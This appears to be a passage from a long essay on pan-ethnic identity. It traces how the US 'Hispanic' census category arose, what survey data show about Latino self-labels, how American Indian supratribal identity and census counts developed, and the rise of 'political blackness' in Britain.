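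The Census Bureau adopted the category after the 1970 census, which heavily undercounted minorities and, by the Bureau's estimate, missed 5.3 million Americans in all. That year's long form asked whether people were of Spanish origin, but it went to only a small sample of households, the question wasn't in Spanish, and the Bureau had done little to explain why the question mattered. On the race question, the recommended answer for a Mexican American was "White". The US Commission on Civil Rights called the handling of Spanish-speaking people "confusing and disastrous", as WNYC Studios notes in another interview with Mora. Mexican American and Puerto Rican groups attacked the count in letters to national newspapers. Officials needed a better question for 1980, and they needed these groups to support it.

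The Spanish International Network, which later became Univision, wanted to sell national advertising. Companies such as McDonald's and Kraft wanted to know how many viewers there were and how much they earned. The network hired agencies to survey consumers, but the surveys convinced advertisers less than census figures would have.

Somebody also had to choose a name. The Nixon administration had pressed the Bureau to set up an advisory board of Mexican Americans, Puerto Ricans and some Cubans who had donated to Nixon, and its members went through the options:

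- "Brown" appealed to Chicano nationalists, who thought of Latin Americans as a people of mixed origins. Statisticians feared that Filipinos, Native Americans and South Asians would choose it too, and that light-skinned Latinos wouldn't.
- "Latin American" sounded foreign, and the board wanted to present an American minority whose members had fought in the country's wars.
- "Spanish-speaking" left out people who had grown up with English.
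- "Spanish surname" left out people like Vicente Fox, later the president of Mexico.
- "Hispanic" was common in New Mexico, where many of the activists came from. When the Bureau tested it in California, people didn't necessarily recognize it.

A census question is of little use if people don't recognize themselves in it, so the Census Bureau's director called the Latino advocacy organizations in Washington, and then the broadcasters. La Raza held town halls in Miami, New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, where speakers held up the new form and told people that this was their category. The broadcasters ran commercials, documentaries and a day-long telethon on which performers from across Latin America urged viewers to fill out the census. Efrén Herrera, a kicker for the Seattle Seahawks, introduced his family to viewers in English and Spanish.

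Once the count was done, La Raza could use it to show the Department of Education how far Latino schooling lagged behind that of whites, and ask for money. Univision published a marketing manual that presented census income figures as "Hispanic buying power". Officials, activists and broadcasters got to know each other well. People moved from government posts to activist groups and on to media companies, and one of them told Mora that the world of Hispanic leaders was so small that they could easily call one another. They also borrowed each other's arguments. According to Joppke, broadcasters claimed minority status when they applied for licenses. After the Reagan administration cut federal grants in the early 1980s, activists promoted the Hispanic market to corporate sponsors.

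The organizers didn't need a precise definition of "Hispanic", and one would have caused trouble. Requiring people to speak Spanish would have excluded many grandchildren of immigrants. A shared history of oppression by Anglos, which was central to Chicano politics, meant nothing to middle-class Cubans who opposed Castro. Some people disliked the word "Hispanic" because it recalled the Spanish conquest, and preferred "Latino". So the organizers spoke of a common culture in general terms and described Hispanics as hardworking, religious and devoted to their families, a description that would fit almost any group. They also told ordinary people that they could be Hispanic and still be Mexican or Cuban.

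The vagueness of the Hispanic category had limits. Census officials regularly compared Hispanics with non-Hispanic whites and non-Hispanic blacks, so in practice the category worked much like a race. Activists who presented Hispanics as a disadvantaged minority had to play down how well many Cubans were doing.

### The law of 1976 and the census of 1980

In 1976 Congress passed Public Law 94-311, which called for better statistics on "Americans of Spanish origin or descent". It defined them as people who identify themselves as being of Spanish-speaking background and trace their origin to Mexico, Puerto Rico, Cuba, Central and South America or other Spanish-speaking countries. This definition includes immigrants from Spain but not from Brazil. Because it relies partly on self-identification, the category is less purely assigned than "Oriental" was.

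In 1977, to carry out the law, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which also defined "Asian or Pacific Islander". The directive recommended that agencies ask about race and Hispanic ethnicity separately, and the 1980 census did so. Hispanics could therefore be of any race. Joppke notes that one reason was to avoid shrinking the counts of other minorities. If "Hispanic" had been a race, a black Puerto Rican who chose it would not have been counted as black. A 1997 revision changed the official label to "Hispanic or Latino".

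### Did the state create the identity?

Joppke admires Mora's book but thinks it understates how early the state acted. Before La Raza had adopted the wider label, the Nixon administration set up the Cabinet Committee on Opportunities for Spanish Speaking People to win votes. Joppke calls it the first organization with a pan-ethnic name. In 1972 Nixon's campaign buses played mariachi in the Southwest and salsa and cumbia in the East. His share of the Spanish-speaking vote rose from 7 percent in 1968 to 35 percent in 1972. Joppke would therefore add vote-seeking politicians to Mora's three parties and put them first.

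However, the committee was a response to Mexican American and Puerto Rican protests. Latin American groups had also formed alliances earlier. *Panethnicity as a reactive identity*, a 2020 article by the sociologists Daniel Martínez and Kelsey Gonzalez, lists labor disputes, immigration reform, aid to refugees and opposition to US intervention in Latin America among the causes that brought these groups together during the twentieth century. The state had also tried classification before without creating a shared identity. It made "Mexican" a race in 1930, and the people it classified that way fought the label. A category on a form evidently wasn't enough, at least when it offered people only a lower status.

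Activists asked for the category, but they did so under rules that the federal government had made. It gave money to national minorities and very little to regional ones, and it judged need by statistics. Under different rules, La Raza might well have remained a Mexican American organization. The official count then gave the activists' alliance a reach and permanence it would have struggled to get otherwise.

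The Spanish language, the other rival explanation, can't have been sufficient to make Hispanics a group, because Mexicans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans had shared it long before they shared an identity. It did make some things much easier, such as broadcasting the same telethon to Los Angeles and Miami. No network could have done that for Koreans and Filipinos in their parents' languages. Even with a shared language, the network paired Mexican anchors with Puerto Rican and Cuban reporters on its nightly news, and trained them to drop their regional accents and slang in favor of what the industry came to call "Walter Cronkite Spanish". It also cast people with olive skin and dark eyes for a "Latin look", and critics later accused it of overlooking black Latinos.

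If the category did create the identity, more people should have felt Hispanic after 1980 than before. Mora told WNYC that 20 to 25 percent of Latinos said they felt Hispanic in the first study, in 1989, and that more than 90 percent have said so since 2012. Much of this rise probably comes from changes in the questions. In a national survey of 1989–90, 10 to 20 percent, depending on generation, gave a pan-ethnic label as a *primary* identity, sometimes along with other labels. In 2006, about 90 percent said they thought of themselves at least somewhat strongly as Hispanic or Latino, but only 39 percent used that as their primary label.

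A better comparison comes from a study of Mexican-origin families in Los Angeles and San Antonio, which Martínez and Gonzalez also cite. In 2000, 16 percent of the people first interviewed in 1965 identified primarily in pan-ethnic terms, compared with 29 percent of their children. The children had grown up while the category was spreading, which fits Mora's account, but they were also a generation further removed from Mexico, and the study can't separate the two effects.

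### A reactive identity

Some sociologists think hostility explains more of pan-ethnic identity than census forms do. A reactive identity is one people take up, or hold more strongly, in response to prejudice and exclusion. For example, a young woman born in Houston might think of herself as American until classmates keep telling her to go back to Mexico. She may then decide that if she isn't going to be accepted as American, she will be Latina and proud of it. If this happens often, the people most exposed to exclusion should be the most likely to choose a pan-ethnic label.

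Martínez and Gonzalez looked for this pattern in the Pew Research Center's 2013 National Survey of Latinos, in which 5,103 people named the term they used most often for themselves. Of the 4,944 people they analyzed, 56 percent chose a national-origin term, 21 percent "Hispanic/Latino" and 23 percent "American". They then estimated how each characteristic was related to the odds of choosing one term over another, holding the other characteristics constant. For example, if 50 English speakers chose "Hispanic/Latino" for every 100 who chose "American", an odds ratio of 4 for Spanish speakers would mean that 200 Spanish speakers chose "Hispanic/Latino" for every 100 who chose "American".

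| Characteristic | Odds of "Hispanic/Latino" over "American" | Odds of "Hispanic/Latino" over an origin term |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly speaks Spanish (compared with mainly English) | 4.3 times | no clear difference |
| Bilingual (compared with mainly English) | 2.4 times | no clear difference |
| Gives "Hispanic/Latino" as race (compared with white) | 1.6 times | no clear difference |
| Did not finish high school (compared with college graduates) | 1.6 times | no clear difference |
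| Immigrant (compared with third generation or later) | 1.9 times | 0.6 times |
| US citizen (compared with noncitizens) | 0.3 times | 1.2 times |

The middle column fits the idea of a reactive identity. Noncitizens, Spanish speakers and people with little schooling, who have the most reason to feel shut out, were more likely to choose "Hispanic/Latino" over "American". Martínez and Gonzalez suggest that by the third generation many people have lost the accent and the ties to Latin America that would mark them as foreign, so they can pass as American.

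The right-hand column fits much less well. Language, race and schooling made no clear difference to whether people chose the pan-ethnic label or a national one, and immigrants and noncitizens leaned toward the national one. If exclusion makes people less likely to call themselves American, it seems to lead them to "Mexican" or "Salvadoran" at least as readily as to "Latino", so the young woman in Houston could just as well decide to be proud of being Mexican.

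Other results also fit the theory poorly. Respondents who gave their race as black might be expected to face more discrimination than white Latinos, but they were no more likely to choose the pan-ethnic label, though they made up only 5 percent of the sample. People who called themselves Hispanic or Latino were also more satisfied with their lives, and more hopeful about the next ten years, than those who called themselves American. They could still be reacting to hostility, but one wouldn't first expect these answers from people who feel rejected. The race result may be partly circular, since someone who insists that "Latino" is her race is likely to choose the same word as her label.

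The more serious weakness is that the model has no measure of discrimination. It includes language, citizenship and schooling, and the reader has to infer the hostility. Martínez and Gonzalez write only that pan-ethnicity "may" be a reactive identity. Their results support this explanation more strongly for why some Latinos don't call themselves American than for why they unite with other Latinos.

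Republicans also had about 37 percent lower odds than Democrats of choosing "Hispanic/Latino" over "American". Cubans, who had easier paths to citizenship than most and stronger reasons to think of themselves as white, were less likely than Mexican Americans to choose the pan-ethnic label over either alternative.

### What Latinos call themselves now

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Hispanics Are Divided on Whether Their Identity Helps or Hurts Them*, published in July 2026, reports an October 2025 survey of 4,923 Hispanic adults. Eighty-four percent had at some point described themselves with a pan-ethnic term such as "Hispanic" or "Latino", and 80 percent had used their country of origin on its own. But only 27 percent used a pan-ethnic term most often, alone or with "American", while 53 percent most often used a label that named their country of origin and 18 percent most often used "American".

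These last figures are almost the same as those for Asian Americans in Pew's earlier survey. Yet about a quarter of Latinos said that Hispanics in the United States share a common culture, while 9 percent of Asian adults said the same of Asians. The match may be partly coincidence, because the two surveys offered somewhat different options, but it does not support the cultural explanation.

Sixty-one percent of Latinos surveyed said that being Hispanic was extremely or very important to how they think about themselves. The table breaks down the answers by generation and by 2024 presidential vote. The survey counts people born in Puerto Rico as immigrants.

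| | Immigrants | Second generation | Third or later | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity extremely or very important | 71% | 57% | 51% | 42% | 69% |
| Report linked fate | 65% | 67% | 55% | about 43% | 75% |
| Mostly use an origin label | 67% | 49% | 34% | 35% | 54% |
| Mostly use "American" | 5% | 22% | 40% | 43% | 22% |
| Remainder, nearly all pan-ethnic | 28% | 29% | 26% | 22% | 24% |

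The last row, the share who put the pan-ethnic label first, is 100 minus the two rows above it, so it includes the few people who gave no answer. That share stays at somewhat over a quarter across generations, while later generations mostly replace "Mexican" with "American". As among Asian Americans, later generations can therefore prefer the pan-ethnic label to an origin term, as Martínez and Gonzalez found, without being more likely to use it.

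The figures for later generations leave out people who no longer call themselves Hispanic, such as a man who has one Mexican great-grandparent but ticks only "white", so attachment probably declines more steeply than the table shows. In 2017 Pew Research Center estimated that 97 percent of immigrants with Hispanic ancestry identified as Hispanic, compared with 77 percent in the third generation and 50 percent in the fourth and beyond.

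### One label and two meanings

Nearly half of Latino voters chose Donald Trump in 2024. Latinos who voted for Trump and those who voted for Kamala Harris are about equally likely to put a pan-ethnic label first. The two-point gap in the table is well within the margins of error, which Axios' *Latino voters' divide now cuts through identity* gives as 5.7 points for Trump voters and 4.2 for Harris voters. Majorities of both groups also prefer "Hispanic" to the other pan-ethnic terms.

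Latinos who voted for Harris and Latinos who voted for Trump differ on how much being Latino matters in their lives. Three-quarters of Harris voters said that what happens to Latinos in the United States affects their own lives a great deal or a fair amount, whereas 57 percent of Trump voters said it affects them little or not at all. Pew Research Center also asked how often they feel a responsibility to look out for other Latinos. Sixty-one percent of Trump voters said never or not too often, compared with 20 percent of Harris voters. Most Trump voters said being Hispanic neither helps nor hurts their chances of getting ahead, while Harris voters were about evenly split between saying it hurts and saying it makes no difference.

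The way the category was built helps explain this. Mora describes activists who promoted "Hispanic" as the name of a disadvantaged minority, and broadcasters who promoted it as the name of a rising market of religious, hardworking families. A Trump voter in the Rio Grande Valley can fully accept the second description without feeling responsible for a Dominican in New York, and he can keep using the word without accepting the first. By contrast, few Latinos have adopted terms with a more specific political meaning. Only 1 percent prefer "Latinx", a gender-neutral form popular among some activists.

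The survey gives some support to the idea of a reactive identity, though more for linked fate than for the label. Thirty-nine percent of Harris voters said someone who wasn't Hispanic had discriminated against them in the past year because of their background, compared with 15 percent of Trump voters. Respondents also seem to feel tied to those in the most danger. Pew fielded the survey while the administration was expanding deportations, and more Latinos said their lives were affected by what happens to immigrants in the country illegally than by what happens to legal immigrants. The gap was 64 versus 57 percent among immigrants and, less clearly, 51 versus 47 percent among the US-born.

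The direction of causation is hard to determine. Discrimination may lead people to feel a linked fate and vote for Harris, but people who already care about being Latino may notice more slights and describe more of them as discrimination. The gaps by vote remained after Pew accounted for income, religion, age, generation and other factors, but Pew acknowledges that it didn't measure some that could matter, such as skin color and how often people speak Spanish in public. The gaps between Hispanic Republicans and Democrats are mostly smaller than those between Trump and Harris voters.

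### The standard of 2024 and the census of 2030

The 1970s decision to make "Hispanic" an ethnicity rather than a race left many people without a race to choose. A Mexican American who ticked "Hispanic" still had to say whether she was white, black, Asian or American Indian, and many Latinos answered "Some other race". This made the race data less useful for enforcing civil rights law. After a review that began in 2022, OMB (2024) revised the standard for the first time since 1997. Federal forms were to ask a single question, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", with boxes that included "Hispanic or Latino" and a new category, "Middle Eastern or North African". People could choose as many as applied. Some researchers worried that Afro-Latinos would be harder to identify in the results if fewer of them ticked a second box.

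In Hacking's terms, this was another round of the loop. The revision also brought "Hispanic" closer to being a race in official statistics than anything since the "Mexican" entry of 1930. Writing when the Bureau was first considering a combined question, Joppke noted the irony that a separate listing had taken away the privileges of whiteness in 1930 but could bring benefits after the civil rights laws.

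The revision is still in force, but federal forms reflect little of it. OMB (2024) gave agencies until March 2029 to comply. In September 2025, OMB (2025) said the new standard would "continue to be in effect" but extended its deadlines, and agencies now have until September 2029 to comply. Three months later, the government's chief statistician, Mark Calabria, disclosed that the Trump administration was reviewing the revision and how it had been approved, according to NPR's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories* (2025). In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year to submit their compliance plans. In May, the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the combined question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey, and went back to the 1997 standard, according to TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection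 on Race*.

The Census Bureau has since proposed removing race and ethnicity from the 2030 census altogether, on the ground that the count should be "colorblind". The census has included a question about race since 1790. The draft rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), published on September 10, would also exclude most noncitizens from the count. The public had submitted 149,928 comments by the time the comment period closed on November 2, according to the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026).

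The Bureau apparently plans to go ahead. TPM's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes* describes a leaked draft of the final rule, which would still allow other surveys to ask about race and ethnicity. In the draft, the Bureau defends the change partly by pointing out that officials used census data to intern Japanese Americans. Critics reply that the accuracy of the sample surveys depends on the full census, and that without the data it would be much harder to prove discrimination in how voting districts are drawn.

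One objection came from the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund (MALDEF), founded in 1968, one of the groups the census director telephoned for help before the 1980 count. In its comment, MALDEF (2026), which now describes itself as a Latino civil rights organization, says that it relies on census data to bring and win voting rights cases. It warns that the proposal would make Latinos less visible. The Bureau must send Congress its list of topics for 2030 by April 1, 2027. Texas Public Radio's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the plan will probably face lawsuits and that a new administration could still reverse it in 2029.

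## American Indians

Federal officials count American Indians as one race but also deal with them as members of separate tribes, each with its own government and often its own treaties. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Indian Entities Recognized by and Eligible To Receive Services* (2026) lists 575 recognized tribes. Before Europeans arrived, the ancestors of these peoples neither had nor needed a common name for themselves. The Cherokee in the Southeast and the Yurok in northern California spoke unrelated languages and had never heard of each other.

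### One race and 575 governments

When Congress passed the Indian Reorganization Act in 1934, it had to define who was an Indian. The definition, still in the U.S. Code, covers members of recognized tribes, their descendants who lived on a reservation in June 1934, and "all other persons of one-half or more Indian blood". The last clause applies regardless of tribe, so a man whose grandparents came from four different tribes counted as an Indian even if none of those tribes accepted him as a member.

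Most of what is valuable in Indian law, however, belongs to tribes. Goldberg-Ambrose (1994), in *Of Native Americans and Tribal Members*, describes the tribe as the basic unit of federal Indian law for many purposes. The United States signed treaties with tribes, and tribes hold reservation land, fishing and water rights, and powers of government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026) says that recognition also makes a tribe eligible for federal programs and gives the government a legal duty of trust toward it. The Lumbee of North Carolina lacked most of these benefits for almost seventy years, under a 1956 act of Congress that called them Indians but denied them federal services. They joined the list of federally recognized tribes in 2026, after President Trump signed a recognition law in December 2025, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Lumbee Tribe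 added to federal recognition list* (2026).

The courts have given tribes a reason to insist that they are more than parts of a race. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), non-Indian employees of the Bureau of Indian Affairs challenged its hiring preference for Indians. The Supreme Court upheld the preference because it was based on the political status of tribes, not on race. Valandra (2005) goes further and argues that treating Native identity as racial or ethnic is wrong because it is a matter of nationality. On that view, an alliance of tribes is more like an alliance of small countries than a pan-ethnic movement.

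But officials also had a large part in deciding what counted as a tribe. Goldberg-Ambrose writes that before contact with Europeans, people often acted together only as an extended family, a village or a band. When prospectors found oil on Navajo land in the 1920s, they wanted someone who could sign a lease for all the Navajo. Navajo leaders spoke only for their own localities, so the Bureau of Indian Affairs created a central government that could sign. Elsewhere, the federal government divided the Sioux among several reservations to weaken them militarily, and put the Salish and Kootenai together on one. People in merged tribes often came to identify with their reservation, so some tribal identities also grew out of categories imposed by outsiders.

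Membership rules then defined who belonged to a tribe. In 1887 Congress began dividing communal tribal land into individual plots. To decide who was eligible, federal enumerators compiled rolls listing each person's "blood quantum", the fraction of their ancestry that was Indian. Gonzales (1998), in *The (Re)Articulation of American Indian Identity*, notes that they often had to rely on neighbors' word or their own judgment. Tribes still use these rolls, but since 1934 they have set their own membership rules. Most tribes that require a blood quantum ask for at least one-quarter, and they usually distinguish the tribe's own blood from Indian blood in general. A person whose ancestors were all Indian but came from several tribes can therefore fall short of the requirement in every one of them.

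### Boarding schools and relocation

From 1879, when the army officer Richard Henry Pratt opened the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania, the federal government sent Indian children to distant boarding schools to assimilate them. Staff cut the children's hair and punished them for speaking their own languages. Many pupils were miserable, and some died. Carlisle mixed children from dozens of tribes, partly so that they would have to speak English. An Apache boy and a Lakota boy in the same dormitory could then talk to each other in English, as the US-born grandchildren of Asian immigrants later could, and they shared grievances about their teachers.

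Some former pupils stayed in touch, and in 1911 a group of educated Indians, several with ties to Carlisle, founded the Society of American Indians, the first national political organization run by Indians. A common language and a shared grievance were enough to start the organization, but it never gained a mass membership. Its members were mostly professionals with few followers on the reservations, and it faded in the 1920s.

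After the Second World War, the Bureau of Indian Affairs encouraged Indians to move from reservations to cities by paying their fares and helping them find work. Gonzales cites an estimate that this relocation program moved more than 100,000 people in the 1950s and 1960s. One of them was LaNada Boyer, the daughter of a tribal chairman on the Shoshone-Bannock reservation in Idaho, who took a bus to San Francisco in January 1965. In a memoir for the American Indian Culture and Research Journal (1994), she recalls that the reservation had no jobs and that her home town had only just taken down its "No Indians or Dogs Allowed" signs.

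A newcomer to San Francisco or Chicago might not find another family from her tribe, but she could find other Indians. Indian centers, powwows and sports teams took in Indians of any tribe, because few tribes had enough people in one city to support their own. Adam Fortunate Eagle, a Chippewa from the Red Lake reservation in Minnesota, owned a termite company near San Francisco, lived in a suburban house and drove a Cadillac. In *Urban Indians and the Occupation of Alcatraz Island*, he describes how his friendship with Cy Williams drew him back into Indian life. Williams was a Chippewa machinist from another reservation who had come through the relocation program. Fortunate Eagle admits that his early dancing was a Hollywood imitation. He could easily have assimilated, but instead he became active as an Indian while living in the city.

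### Termination

In 1944 about 80 delegates from some 50 tribes met in Denver and founded the National Congress of American Indians (NCAI). Several had attended boarding schools or worked for the Bureau of Indian Affairs. Unlike the Society of American Indians, the NCAI could draw on elected tribal governments, many of which had organized under the 1934 act. According to Goldberg-Ambrose, more than 172 tribes accepted that act. Okamoto found that single-nationality associations helped Asian American coalitions form, and tribal governments seem to have helped Indians form coalitions in the same way.

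The NCAI soon had a threat to organize against, a federal policy called termination. In August 1953 Congress adopted a resolution that called for ending federal supervision of tribes as soon as possible. The policy removed federal recognition from tribes and federal protection from their land. Its supporters said it would free Indians to enjoy the same citizenship as everyone else. Over the following years the government terminated 109 tribes and bands. The Menominee of Wisconsin, who ran a successful sawmill, lost their status in 1961 and spent more than a decade getting it back.

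A tribe that Congress hadn't named yet had good reason to think it might be next. In February 1954 the NCAI called an emergency conference in Washington, and dozens of tribes sent delegates to oppose the bills. Congress knew which tribe it was terminating, whereas the attackers Asian Americans feared after the killing of Vincent Chin might not know or care about a victim's nationality. The tribes had a common cause because they all held the same kind of legal status, and if Congress could take it from the Menominee, it could take it from the Navajo. Goldberg-Ambrose argues that most tribal members have supported a wider Indian political community for this sort of reason, as a way to strengthen their own tribes.

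### Alcatraz

The young urban Indians who occupied Alcatraz had more ambitious ideas about unity. The federal government had closed the prison on the island, in San Francisco Bay, in 1963. In March 1964, five Lakota men landed and claimed the island under the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which they read as giving the Sioux a right to unused federal land. They left after about four hours.

On November 9, 1969, fourteen Indian students from Berkeley, Santa Cruz and San Francisco State landed on Alcatraz and stayed overnight. A party of 89 came on November 20 and settled in. Calling themselves Indians of All Tribes, they claimed the island "in the name of all American Indians" and asked for a museum, a training school and centers for Native American studies, religion and ecology. They also cited the Fort Laramie treaty, extending to all Indians a claim that five Sioux men had made for the Sioux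 in 1964. Supporters came from across the country, and the occupation lasted nineteen months, until June 11, 1971.

In *Alcatraz Is Not an Island*, Chavers, one of the students involved in the occupation, credits them with much of the later change in federal policy. The timing seems to support him. President Nixon asked Congress to renounce termination in July 1970, while the island was still occupied, and in 1975 Congress passed a law that let tribes run federal programs themselves.

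*The Resurgent Indian* (Eschbach 1998) summarizes the account of the anthropologist George Castile, who gives most of the credit to less visible work. From the mid-1960s, the Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal antipoverty agency, gave money directly to tribal leaders instead of routing it through the Bureau of Indian Affairs. The leaders got used to being in charge, and Nixon had his own reasons to agree with them. Castile dismisses the occupiers as "media chiefs". Vine Deloria Jr., a Sioux writer, was also wary of romanticizing Alcatraz. He pointed to the "fish-ins" that began in Washington State in 1964, which had a definite goal and eventually led to a court ruling that upheld the fishing rights of the Northwest tribes.

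Castile is probably right that self-determination was under way before the occupation. But even if the occupation had little effect on federal policy, it could have changed how Indians, and people with some Indian ancestry, thought of themselves.

### Why the census count rose

Between 1960 and 1990, the number of people the census counted as American Indians or Alaska Natives rose from 552,000 to 1,959,000. The sociologist Joane Nagel (1995) tried to explain the increase in *American Indian Ethnic Renewal*. Demographers had already established that births couldn't account for it. In *The Growing American Indian Population, 1960–1990*, Passel (1996) added the next decade's births to each census count, subtracted the deaths, and compared the result with the next count.

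| Decade | Growth in the count | Births minus deaths | Growth left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 275,600 | 184,400 | 91,200 |
| 1970–1980 | 593,100 | 227,600 | 365,500 |
| 1980–1990 | 538,800 | 350,200 | 188,700 |

Over the thirty years, the census count of American Indians grew by about 645,000 more people than births and deaths can explain. Immigration can't explain the difference either, since the 1990 census found only 48,700 foreign-born American Indians. The count also grew among people born in the same decade. The 1950 census found about 96,000 Indians born in the 1940s, and the 1990 census found 223,000. A generation can't grow as it ages unless people join it. Demographers call this "ethnic switching", which here mostly means that people who used to report themselves as white, or whom others had recorded as white, now reported that they were Indian.

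Nagel proposed three causes. Federal Indian policy first brought people of different tribes together and later directed money to Indians. The civil rights movement made minority identities something to be proud of. Indian activism, from Alcatraz to the American Indian Movement, gave people with Indian ancestry a reason to claim it. Eschbach reports that Nagel's subsequent book treats this "Red Power" activism as pivotal, more for the pride it spread than for its political victories.

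The most obvious rival explanation is that the Census Bureau changed its method. Until 1950 an enumerator usually decided a person's race, by appearance or local reputation. From 1970 people chose their own, and the 1960 census mixed the two methods. An enumerator in 1950 would probably have recorded a woman in Alabama with a Cherokee grandmother as white, whatever she considered herself. The change may well explain some of the unexpected growth of the 1960s, but it can't easily explain the much larger unexpected growth of the 1970s, because people chose their own race in both the 1970 and 1980 censuses. Still, without self-identification, the census would have missed much of the later switching.

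Another explanation was that earlier censuses had missed Indians who had moved to cities. Passel found that better coverage could account for only part of the growth in the 1960s. The geography doesn't suggest that people had simply moved from reservations either, since all of the unexplained growth in that decade was in states without historically large Indian populations. Eschbach found in *Changing identification among American Indians and Alaska natives* that changes in classification accounted for most of the population's spread across the country between 1930 and 1990, and migration for much less. In the 1980s the count rose by 117 percent in Alabama, where few relocated Navajo had settled.

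Some Indians suspect the newcomers of wanting scholarships or jobs. That may explain some applications to join tribes, but it poorly explains census answers, which bring the respondent nothing. Programs generally require tribal enrollment or proof of ancestry, and the census asks for neither. A loss of stigma seems a more likely explanation. Bob Ferguson, historian for the Mississippi Choctaw, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that for decades people with Indian ancestry didn't admit it, but "Now, it's all-American." *Census Finds Many Claiming New Identity* (Johnson, 1991) reports that a 48-year-old woman who had just ticked "American Indian" for the first time said she no longer had to pretend.

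Lower stigma is compatible with Nagel's account, but it makes the effect of activism harder to isolate. The 1970 census took place less than five months after the Alcatraz landing, so the occupation can't have caused much of the growth of the 1960s. The largest surplus came in the 1970s, the decade of Red Power, but that decade also brought more federal money and a growing interest in ancestry among white Americans. We can't separate the effects of these causes using national totals.

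It's also unclear how much the new identity meant to those who claimed it. Eschbach asks how much of it was "symbolic ethnicity", the sociologist Herbert Gans's term for an ethnicity that people choose freely and that has little effect on their lives. In 1990 about 8.8 million people reported Indian ancestry, but only 1,959,000 gave Indian as their race, so even a small shift among people with a remote Indian ancestor could swell the count. Changing the census question could also swell it. In 2000 the Census Bureau first let people mark more than one race. The Population Reference Bureau (2002) calculated that the number of American Indian children had grown since 1990 by 21 percent if it included only those with a single race, and by 99 percent if it included those with more than one.

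### Tribal and supratribal identity

The sociologist Stephen Cornell's *The Return of the Native* (1988) approaches the Indian revival through political organization and distinguishes how people organize to act together from how they conceive of themselves. Goldberg-Ambrose explains that the two often didn't match before Europeans came. The Cheyenne, for instance, held ceremonies that brought all their kinship groups together, but smaller groups generally made political decisions. Dealing with the United States pushed Indians to organize politically as tribes. A "supratribal" identity as Indians developed later, and in Cornell's account people held it alongside their tribal identity.

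When tribal and pan-Indian loyalties conflict, the tribe often comes first, even for organizations that represent all Indians. In 1973, Sioux traditionalists and members of the American Indian Movement occupied the town of Wounded Knee in South Dakota, largely to protest the elected tribal government. The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI) quickly backed the tribal government, despite evidence of its harsh methods. The NCAI's director called the occupation a "clear threat" to the sovereignty of all tribes.

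The Hoopa and Yurok of northern California quarreled over timber income. They speak unrelated languages, but in 1891 the federal government joined their lands into one reservation. In the 1950s timber from the Hoopa part began to bring in substantial money, which the Interior Department paid only to members of the Hoopa Valley Tribe. A group of mostly Yurok plaintiffs, eventually more than 3,000, sued the United States for a share, and in 1973 a federal court ruled that the income belonged to all the Indians of the reservation. The dispute went on until 1988, when Congress divided the land again, giving the Hoopa a forested square and the Yurok a strip along the Klamath River.

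Being Indian gave neither the Hoopa nor the Yurok a claim to the timber. Their rights depended on membership in a tribe or a connection to that reservation, and each additional Yurok claimant reduced every Hoopa family's share. Resisting termination did not create this conflict, because a tribe could defend another's recognition without giving up any of its own.

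## Political blackness in Britain

In the 1970s a Sikh foundry worker in Birmingham or a Gujarati student in London might call himself black. Many British activists of South Asian, Caribbean and African descent used the word to mark a shared experience of racism, and sociologists later named this usage "political blackness". Most of these activists, or their parents, had come from British colonies or former colonies after the Second World War, and white Britons commonly classed them all as "coloured". The activists kept roughly the same grouping but gave it a new name and meaning, much as students in California did when they replaced "Oriental" with "Asian American".

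### Separate jobs and common laws

Asian and Caribbean workers had little to do with each other at first. Asians mostly worked in factories, foundries and textile mills, while Caribbean migrants went into transport, hospitals and hotels (Sivanandan, 1981). Ambalavaner Sivanandan, who ran the Institute of Race Relations in London and became the best-known defender of political blackness, writes in *From Resistance to Rebellion* that this division of labor kept the two groups apart and gave them little ground for a common struggle. Okamoto's findings on Asian Americans would predict the same result.

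Immigration law gave Indian, Pakistani and West Indian migrants a common grievance. In 1961 and 1962, their organizations campaigned together against a bill to restrict immigration from the Commonwealth. The bill passed, and the alliance lapsed. Migrants were busy bringing over their families before the rules tightened further, finding housing and getting their children into school.

A more militant movement began in 1965, after the American activist Malcolm X visited London. Michael de Freitas, a Trinidadian who took the name Michael X, led the new Racial Action Adjustment Society with Roy Sawh, a Guyanese of Indian descent, and others. That May, Asian workers at a textile mill in Preston went on strike because the managers wanted them to run more machines for proportionately less pay. The white workers and the union sided with the managers. The Society came to Preston to help at the strikers'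 invitation. The strike failed, but one of the strikers became an organizer for the Society. Leonard (2021) recounts that when the Black Power leader Stokely Carmichael came to London in 1967, he was surprised to see raised fists among young Pakistanis.

In March 1968 the Labour government took about a week to pass a law aimed at Asians in Kenya who held British passports. Passport holders there could no longer enter Britain freely unless a parent or grandparent had been born or naturalized in Britain, a condition that usually excluded Asians but not white settlers. In April the Conservative politician Enoch Powell gave a speech predicting that immigration would end in bloodshed, and London dockers marched on Parliament to demand that immigration stop. On the day of their second march, representatives of more than fifty organizations met in Leamington Spa and founded the Black People's Alliance.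 The organizations included the Indian Workers' Associations, the West Indian Standing Conference, the Racial Action Adjustment Society and the Universal Coloured People's Association, led by the Nigerian playwright Obi Egbuna. In January 1969, by Sivanandan's count, the Alliance led more than 7,000 people to Downing Street to demand the repeal of the immigration acts.

The Alliance's members kept their independence and dealt with local problems themselves, so an Indian association could go on fighting for the right of Sikh bus drivers to wear turbans while a Caribbean one fought the placement of West Indian children in schools for the "educationally subnormal". Immigration law suited joint action because repeal would have helped all of them. The Immigration Act of 1971 made this common interest clearer. It gave a right of abode mainly to people with family ties to Britain, nearly all of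 them white, and let police arrest anyone they reasonably suspected of having entered illegally. Officers enforcing it had little reason to stop a white Australian or to distinguish between Jamaicans and Pakistanis.

It is much harder to establish how many people felt part of this movement. Sivanandan claims that almost every black person in the country identified with Black Power, but he was a participant and gives no evidence. Most Black Power activists came from the Caribbean, and they recruited relatively few Asians.

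### Southall

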